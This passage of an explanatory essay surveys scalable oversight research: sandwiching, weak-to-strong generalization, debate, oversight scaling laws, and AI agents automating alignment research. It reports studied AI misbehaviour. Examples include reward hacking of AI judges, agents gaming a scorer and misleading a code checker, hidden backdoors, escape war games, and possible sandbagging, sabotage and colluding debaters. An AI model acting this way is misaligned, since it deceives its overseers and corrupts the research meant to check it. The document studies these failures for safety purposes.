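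Shlegeris returned to the point in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, his review of the book. He argued that you can conclude everyone will die only if you believe that any years with powerful AI beforehand would not change the outcome. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares believed this but had said almost nothing to defend it.

MIRI's side gave some reasons for believing it. The defender who asked about the three years was pessimistic about scientific breakthroughs arriving in time. Another contributor to the MIRI essay thought that people who plan around the window were too confident about what it would look like, and that their hopes were likely to fail together. If five independent plans each had a 20% chance of success, there would be a 67% chance that at least one worked. If all five depend on the same questionable assumption, the chance may be little better than 20%.

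The contributor was confident that superintelligence would be disastrous if it arrived tomorrow, and expected to remain so for at least "a thousand tomorrows" (just under three years). A commenter on Shlegeris's review described his position as going "from alchemy to first-shot-moon-landing in ~3 years" with AI's help. That is a good description of how much the plan requires, but it gives no estimate of how much AI could speed up the research.

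Alexander thinks the risk of catastrophe would be about 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that has years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team that has to rush. Some of that difference comes from the team's quality and computing power, so extra time alone would presumably reduce the risk by less.

None of these estimates comes from a model that others could check, and the three-year figure was chosen for the sake of argument. Greenblatt's own hopes relied on a shorter period of at least six months to a year in which AIs were very helpful for safety work. The contributor asked what would keep AI near that level, since that seemed to require either a pause or a technical barrier. Greenblatt replied that it required neither, only fairly slow progress, though part of the probability he gave it came from scenarios in which leading developers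 deliberately used some of their lead to work on safety.

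## Practising oversight in skills where the AI is better than its overseers

Because an AI's abilities are uneven, the period when all its skills are near human level is shorter, but people can also start practising oversight earlier. Where an AI is already better than some people at one skill, those people can practise supervising it while experts who are better than the AI check how well they did.

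Cotra built her 2021 proposal on this idea. Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness, so it could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to continue whatever text it received, so if the prompt looked like a forum post, it might answer like a misinformed forum user. Cotra wanted to find out how people who know little medicine could get the model to give the best advice it could.

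She was less interested in games such as Go, where a program can score the result. Nothing scores medical advice automatically, and people who rate it may reward answers that only sound good.

Cotra's name for the experiment she had in mind was "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. It has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a task at which a model could do better than a group of non-experts, but not as well as a group of experts.
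2. The non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably. They can question it, retrain it or have it criticise its own answers, but they can't use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written.
3. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts examine the model's work. They compare it with the work of a model that they have supervised themselves.
4. If the non-experts' model is worse, the researchers change the method of supervision and start again.

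The goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check their work once models are better than every expert. Sandwiching can't directly show that a method will still work at that point. Cotra hoped that a method that had worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of skill, would probably keep working when models became slightly better than the best humans.

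### The first sandwiching experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of a simplified version at Anthropic. "Scalable oversight" means supervision that still works when the model is better than its supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

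One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. Another group answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. They had only five minutes for a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so competent readers were effectively non-experts. Each group had five people, who answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

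| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either did alone. They did this by learning how to question it. They came to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer separately, restarting the conversation every time, to see if the model would contradict itself. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it.

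The experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant in each group. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, which was already better than the model, so they didn't fit the design. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which people supervising a superhuman model could not do.

The participants' overconfidence is more worrying than their error rate. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined vote gave an answer with the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. At 99% accuracy, about one would have been wrong instead of 16. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use.

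*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a more realistic task, in which non-experts describe the software they want and a strong model builds it. The experts' part is also harder, because reviewing a large program takes a lot of skill and time, and the reviewer may confuse a coding mistake with a failure to build what the user asked for.

### Weak models as supervisors

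Experiments with people are slow, and they need a task on which experts are still ahead of the model. OpenAI's Superalignment team got round both problems by using a weak model in place of the human non-experts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It gets some of them wrong.
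2. Train a much larger model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The large model might simply learn to copy the small one, mistakes included. But it has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the labels may only need to indicate which task it should do. If so, it can do better than its supervisor, which is what Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

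*PGR = (trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)*

Suppose the small model gets 60% of a test right, the large model gets 75% after training on the small model's labels, and its copy gets 80% after training on correct answers. The PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75. If the large model had only matched the small model's 60%, the PGR would be 0.

A PGR of 0.75 could also come from scores of 60%, 61.5% and 62%, so the PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap. It also doesn't measure how harmful the remaining mistakes are, and in the first example the large model still gets a quarter of its answers wrong.

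Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of extra methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest models | With the widest gap, a "confidence" method raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% |
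| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Training through a series of intermediate models helped |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Intermediate models did not help |

The confidence method rewards the large model during training for keeping its own answer when it is confident and the label disagrees. Another method uses a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one, as in OpenAI's 2023 plan. In chess this worked better than having the weakest model supervise the strongest directly, but it brought only small improvements on the language tasks.

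The poor result on chatbot answers matters most for alignment, because developers train chatbots with models that predict people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human supervision would probably work badly for superhuman models.

Even the good results may be too optimistic. The large models were trained on text by people who could do the language tasks well, but no such text exists for a skill that no human has. A future model may also be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's mistakes.

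Longer training can make the strong model perform worse, since it gradually learns its supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, the PGR would have been about 15 percentage points higher if the researchers had stopped training at the best moment. But they could identify that moment only by looking at the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman task. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that the strong model's performance is limited by the quality of the weak supervisor and by training too hard on the weak labels.

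Researchers still use the same three steps and the same measure, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). But how well the method works seems to depend on how far ahead the strong model is. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the PGR in image recognition fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but larger students recovered more of the performance gap on Burns and colleagues' language tasks.

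### Critics and debates

Researchers can use AI to make the supervisor better, instead of hoping that a model will learn more than its supervisor can teach it. The simplest way is to have a model point out flaws in another model's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which such critiques helped people find faults in summaries and computer code. The critics also made up faults. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious which effect will be larger as models improve.

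In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. A judge who would never have found a flaw in an argument may recognise it once the opposing model points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

Early results were mixed. Debate did best when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and it often helped little when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from the judge reasoning better.

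*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people and a range of AI judges. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about their subject, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

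Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

This is the best evidence so far that debate can correct people who start out wrong, but random guessing would have given a score of 50%. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Even among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, a quarter were wrong.

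The AI judges were less consistent. When Carro and colleagues gave them no initial false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. Accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%. Developers can't use people to judge every answer in a large training run, so poor AI judges would be a serious limitation.

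### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets harder. They had models of different strengths play four games, with one side trying to get past an overseer:

- in Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify a secret killer;
- in debate, a judge tries to choose the correct answer;
- in the backdoor game, an inspector looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program;
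- in a war game, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate Elo ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. They compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In debate, more capable judges won more often, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. More capable attackers were more likely to produce backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide them any better.

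Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often people could safely oversee a model 400 points stronger than the one they already trust. They assumed that oversight could proceed in stages, as in OpenAI's plan. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor game and 9.4% for the war game. The debate rate is close to the 50% that a judge would achieve by picking a side at random. The estimated rates were lower for wider gaps between the two models.

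Adding stages makes each one easier, but all of them have to succeed. Five stages with a 90% chance of success each give an overall chance of only 59%. Many small stages can still be much better than one large one if the overseer has the advantage at equal ability, but if the opponent has it, then according to the calculations, a single stage is best.

These percentages do not estimate the chance of losing control of a real AI. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and people could often spot the backdoors easily. Role-playing an AI's escape from a company is also very different from a real escape. The more useful finding is that the type of oversight matters a great deal, and some types may get relatively easier as both the AI and its overseer improve.

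Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a wide gap can even help. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

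Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one successful pair, the critic could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5%. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

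Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Their tasks also suited a weak judge. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input even if it couldn't write the program. A claim that a research project will produce nothing useful is much harder to check.

### When the model trains against the judge

A judge that copes with a fixed set of answers may do worse when a model is trained on the judge's scores, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes to score higher. This is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent it in reinforcement learning where an AI judge, not a person, gives the rewards (RLAIF).

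In one experiment, a Google model was trained on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge's scores rose while the model's real accuracy eventually fell. In debate training, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each gained from exposing the other's mistakes.

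With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Without it, accuracy peaked at 72.6%, and training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues substituted ordinary AI-judged training for the weak supervisor in the PGR formula and got about 45%. Debate's gain was only two percentage points, but they consider its stability more important. Without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue too long.

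When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, reward hacking came sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. That is encouraging for oversight across a wider gap in ability, though the gap in the main experiment was modest, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may sometimes be too short to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training probably leads models to hack the judge unless developers take measures like this. In a similar experiment by another group, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

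### A model that knows more and a model that resists

The main objection to all this practice is that a model that knows more than its overseers wouldn't necessarily resist correction. A patient who doesn't understand medicine may catch an honest but careless doctor's mistake by asking the same question twice and noticing that the answers differ, but a doctor who wants to poison the patient will make sure the answers agree. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study also checked for inconsistent answers by repeating questions, and this worked on a model that wasn't trying to fool them.

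Cotra accepted in 2021 that her proposal did not directly address a model that behaves well in training only because it expects people to change it if it misbehaves. She replied that small acts of treachery would probably come before large ones, and that researchers with experience of supervising capable models would be better placed to look for them. She also thought that much of the danger came from more ordinary failures, in which people reward work that looks good but isn't.

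A stronger reason to work on the easier problem is that people will have to solve it anyway. Someone who can't tell good medical advice from bad when the adviser is trying to help won't be able to when the adviser is trying to deceive them. Success at sandwiching is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because a method that passes every test on cooperative models could still fail on a scheming one.

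Debate gives overseers some practice with a hostile model, because one side often has to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it can. Kenton and colleagues also prompted their model to behave badly. Debate training still improved its accuracy, and by more than ordinary training did. But a model that misleads people because researchers told it to is not hiding a plan of its own. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and then neither would expose the other's lies.

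### Little progress on fuzzy tasks

Cotra wanted people to practise on tasks that have no automatic score. Most experiments since then have used questions with an answer key, because researchers need one to find out whether the supervision worked. Elasky and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether their findings apply to tasks where a program can't check the answer.

In January 2026 Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its research on scalable oversight had focused on them for a good part of 2025. He said the team didn't really know why, but its best guess was that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable labels. A method that helps a model or a judge to reason would then show no benefit on those tasks, even if it worked on other fuzzy tasks.

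If that guess is right, the methods may be better than the results suggest, but a developer still couldn't confirm this before relying on them. Leike notes that researchers can measure progress on oversight and weak-to-strong generalization with the PGR, which makes these subjects suitable for AI agents that run their own experiments. Calculating the PGR requires correct answers, though, both to score the models and to train the strong ceiling.

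A fuzzy task such as choosing a research direction may have no agreed answer to judge the result by. Suppose non-experts working with an AI choose one project, and experts split evenly between that project and another. The experts' votes can't show whether the non-experts supervised the AI well or the AI talked them into a bad choice.

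## Putting near-human AI to work on alignment research

Choosing a research direction is part of alignment research, so if people can't tell whether an AI has chosen well, they may struggle to rely on it as a researcher. Leike thinks they can cope, as long as the AI is about as good at research as they are. He first argued for building such an AI in 2022, and his reasoning has five steps:

1. People may be unable to align superintelligence by themselves. Humanity can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and this one may not be among them.
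2. An AI doesn't have to be smarter than the best human experts to help. It can work much faster than they do, and developers can run many copies.
3. It is often easier to judge an idea than to think of one. People could ask a model for a hundred alignment ideas, or a million, and keep the best.
4. People can read research done at a human level. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike points out that alignment research is his team's own field, so they should be able to follow what an AI researcher is doing.
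5. If people could work out how to align superintelligence, so could an AI that matches them.

The AI wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned either. Leike notes that it could do useful research without internet access, and even without revealing everything it knew.

If aligning superintelligence is beyond people, it may also be beyond an AI that only equals them. Leike answers that the AI can help align a slightly better researcher, which can then make further progress. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds that building a human-level AI researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could have built an aligned superintelligence without AI help could therefore build the researcher too, and would then have its help.

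Even if ideas are easy to judge, the judgements can be too unreliable to filter a million of them. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's ideas is good, and a reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of a million ideas, the reviewer approves 900 good ones and 9,990 bad ones, so only about one in 12 approved ideas is good. This filtering is still a huge help if researchers can test the approved ideas by experiment. If they can only read and think about them, they are left with convincing proposals that mostly don't work.

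Leike replies that if people can't judge an alignment proposal even with AI's help, they couldn't adopt a good proposal from a human either. Carlsmith thinks the two cases differ because people usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and they may not have good reason to believe this of an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so what counts as "as good as the top experts" depends partly on which experts you ask.

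### When capability research speeds up too

An AI that speeds up alignment research could also speed up the work of making AI more capable. What matters for safety is how much alignment work people finish before AI reaches a dangerous level. If AI makes alignment research *k* times as fast and capability research *m* times as fast, then:

*alignment work done before a given capability level = (k ÷ m) × the amount without AI's help*

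The time available shrinks by a factor of *m*, but each month now contains *k* times as much alignment work.

Suppose AI would take four years to reach the dangerous level without its own help. If AI makes alignment research ten times faster (*k* = 10) and capabilities research five times faster (*m* = 5), it reaches that level in about ten months. Researchers do eight years' worth of alignment work in that time, so they are twice as well prepared as they would have been without AI's help. If *k* is 5 and *m* is 10, AI reaches the dangerous level in less than five months, and researchers have time for only two years' worth of work. They are then half as well prepared, even though alignment research went five times faster.

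Leike conceded in 2022 that a system very similar to his AI researcher could plausibly speed up AI progress more than alignment, since empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on work that resembles ordinary machine-learning work. But he expected companies to automate machine-learning research anyway. In that case *m* will be high whatever alignment researchers do, and they can affect only *k*. If *m* is 10 and alignment research stays at its old speed, people get through a tenth of the work they would have done, so even a *k* of 5 is a great improvement. Carlsmith most fears that fast AI labour will improve capabilities while safety still depends on slow, scarce humans.

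The slowest part of the work limits *k*. If people must spend a fifth of the total effort on reading and judgement that AI can't speed up, *k* can't exceed 5, however fast the rest becomes. The formula also treats a month of hurried work as equal to a month of careful work, although some experiments take a fixed time and people need time to understand the results.

Nobody has measured *k* well. Leike reports an informal poll from late 2025 in which alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies a *k* of about 1.1 to 1.3. That effect is small, and models have improved a lot since the poll, but the estimate is a starting point that doesn't come from a benchmark.

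### Honest mistakes and sabotage

Even if the race goes well, the research itself may fail. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. Developers might get an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top experts and still fail, because that level isn't enough or because they give the AI too little time or computing power. Or they might never get such an AI. He doubts that lack of ability will be the obstacle, since an AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of expert alignment research. He worries more that AIs will have the ability but people won't be able to use it safely.

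Even without scheming, an AI could fail to produce useful alignment research. Alignment is a young field, so there are few good examples to train on, and developers might not do the tedious work of adapting a model to it. They might also be unable to evaluate what it produces. The AI could flatter researchers by confirming their favourite theory, cheat on the tests they set, or write something too unfamiliar for them to judge.

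A scheming AI could sandbag or slip deliberate errors into its research. Deliberate errors are harder to catch than honest mistakes because the AI can choose ones that reviewers tend to miss. A reviewer who catches 95% of honest mistakes may catch far fewer deliberate ones.

You can judge whether a physics textbook is accurate by checking its equations or by finding out who wrote it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and most real judgements use both. For an AI, process-focused evaluation means studying how it behaves where people can check its work, examining its internal workings, and predicting how it will behave elsewhere. A scheming AI could behave well in those checks, so evaluators would have to rely more on its output.

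Carlsmith says that developers who think their AI may be scheming should first look for a different plan. If they have none, they could use the AI, but only for research they can check very robustly, and only until they have learned enough to rule out scheming in later models.

### AI researchers on problems with a score

AI agents have already done some alignment research at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model with a weak model's imperfect labels. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the strong model does as well as it would with correct labels. The agents worked separately but shared their findings and code.

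The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, on which Burns and colleagues had rarely recovered more than a fifth of the gap. Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Another of their methods, which scored 0.75, trained the strong model only on the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the model already grouped similar examples.

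The human result is a weak baseline, because the authors were tuning published methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they used this to find correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. On a coding task where the strong model was supposed to learn from the weak one, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

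The team therefore tried the methods on new problems. The best one also worked in mathematics and coding, but another worked in mathematics and not in coding. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could be chance. They suspected they hadn't drawn out the larger model's own judgements properly, so the method might still work there.

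Chen and colleagues gave agents a task closer to the test-and-fix loop. For each of ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, choose a training method and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another model checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score.

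The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, so a method that closed 60%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks scored zero, rather than the 40% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

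The leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The fixes were often partial. For example, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. But the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably helped. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without making the model worse at something else. This result reflects the difficulty of designing a training method without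 testing it at least as much as it reflects the people's ability.

Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for dividing the labour, not as a direct contest. People would choose what to measure and refine the methods that the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 helped align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is close to Leike's plan. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve that same audit score, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the result doesn't show whether the new training helped with failures outside the ten.

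Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents reran the same method, hoping to score higher by luck, but eight tried to mislead the model that checked their proposals. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

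Agents have done much worse on research without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running models, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

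The authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. The authors also found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But when the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and got weak results, they gave up on them and wrote papers claiming that the approach didn't work. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to draw a general conclusion from a few failed attempts.

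The agents also misjudged their resources. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these systems found many of the faults that the experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without looking for a better approach.

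Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in much the same way. But the study covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. The original authors had spent months on their work. Some of the study's core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team didn't test Anthropic's strongest models, so newer systems may do better.

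AI companies give a more hopeful account. In a June 2026 post cited by Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic treats Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" coding sessions as evidence of AI improving itself. A language model judged those sessions. In July, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that this claim isn't in the 81-page system card. Neither company's claim is specifically about alignment research, so both may be as much evidence about *m* as about *k*.

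### Why measurable problems come first

When a program can score an idea in under an hour, an agent can try 150 ideas and keep the best one, so it doesn't need good judgement about which to try. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves whether a result was interesting and whether to start again, and they did both badly.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In some work, success means improving a number. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to interpret experiments, but further experiments can show that they were wrong. Conceptual research includes forecasting new dangers and building an overall argument that a system is safe. Experiments can't test this work in time, so people can only think and argue about it, and in comparable fields, such as philosophy and futurism, a lot of disagreement never gets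 resolved.

Leike expects developers to make a lot of progress using scores. Where neither the PGR nor an automated audit applies, people could write grading criteria and tighten them whenever a model finds a loophole. He also says that decisions based on research taste take up only a small part of his team's time. But those decisions could matter more than the time they take suggests if they determine what the rest of the work is about.

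It isn't yet clear how much human direction adds. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI (2026) that suggesting research directions was the only meaningful thing people did in the weak-to-strong study. Wen and colleagues found that agents progressed faster when each began with a different direction, because otherwise most of them settled on a few approaches, such as self-training. But in Chen and colleagues' study, 30 runs that started from experienced researchers' ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The benefit Wen and colleagues found may have come from variety rather than human insight.

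In both studies people chose what to measure, and Wen and colleagues expect designing tests to become the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no benchmark to work on if a failure is new, or was too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for several days, so each attempted fix would take days to score instead of an hour. Capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, might then progress faster than alignment research, which would lower *k* ÷ *m* just as the failures became more serious.

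Carlsmith hopes that alignment research with measurable results can help with the rest. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on supervision methods, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and ways to detect scheming. People could then use the results to evaluate conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building a human-level AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, but he thinks people will need some on the way to a safe superintelligence.

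### Copies that make the same mistakes

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how automated alignment research could fail even without sabotage. In its scenario, AI agents and people study the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming. The research looks convincing and the estimate is low, so the developers deploy the model. But the estimate is wrong because of mistakes that neither the agents nor the people noticed.

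Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Developers who train a model on human approval correct only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

Their other worry is that copies of one model had the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. Suppose ten studies each suggest that the next model isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 10%. Someone who treated the studies as independent would be almost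 certain of a conclusion that deserved moderate confidence.

Science usually corrects errors like this in the end. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, until experiments eventually forced them to give up the idea. There may not be time to correct a mistaken belief that a powerful AI is safe, because developers could deploy the AI before anyone finds the error.

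Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which works well against independent mistakes. In the earlier example, a second reviewer with the same accuracy, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would keep 810 of the 900 good ideas but only about 100 of the 9,990 bad ones, so almost nine in ten of the remaining ideas would be good. But if the second reviewer is a copy that makes the same mistakes, it approves the same ideas, and 11 out of 12 are still bad.

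Replication also works best when you know which result to repeat. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* objects that doubtful judgements are spread throughout a project. An agent that writes a program for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and there are too many such choices for anyone to check them all.

Using models from different developers should help, since their training differs, but there is little direct evidence about how much. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 40 scientific research tasks, found that the same tasks tended to be hard for different agents, with a median correlation of 0.77 between pairs of agents. The agents may not have made the same mistakes, since two agents can fail a hard task in different ways. But the two models that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which came from rival companies, both ran experiments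 too small to support a conclusion.

The best protection is a check that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark hidden from their agents, which a method can't pass just by persuading a reviewer. Nobody has an equivalent check for whether a new model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues instead propose a practice exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI's help. Developers would at least learn what kinds of error get through.

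### When to let AI take over the research

At some point people may stop checking the research and leave it to AIs. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt sets out what this would require. He uses "defer" to mean letting AIs do almost all the work of building more capable and better-aligned successors, dealing with outside threats such as other developers' AIs, and making strategic decisions. He thinks deferring in a hurry would be extremely risky and getting more time would be much better. If developers can't get more time, he thinks deferring quickly is probably their best option.

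The AIs would have to meet demanding conditions:

- They must not be scheming. Greenblatt treats this as a separate problem and assumes for most of the essay that somebody has dealt with it.
- They must try to do what people want even on long, confusing tasks whose results nobody can check.
- They must be good at those tasks. As well as doing AI research, they need to anticipate safety problems and make sound decisions when they get little feedback.
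- They must let people correct them, and leave long-term decisions about values to people.

The agents that abandoned their best ideas after a few hours are far from meeting the third condition, even though they reported their results honestly.

Greenblatt doesn't require the AIs to start out perfect, because they could improve themselves and their successors. If each generation removed a fifth of the faults it inherited, about 11% would remain after ten generations, whereas if each added a fifth, there would be about six times as many as at the start. He calls the region where the AIs improve the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but not about how hard it is to reach.

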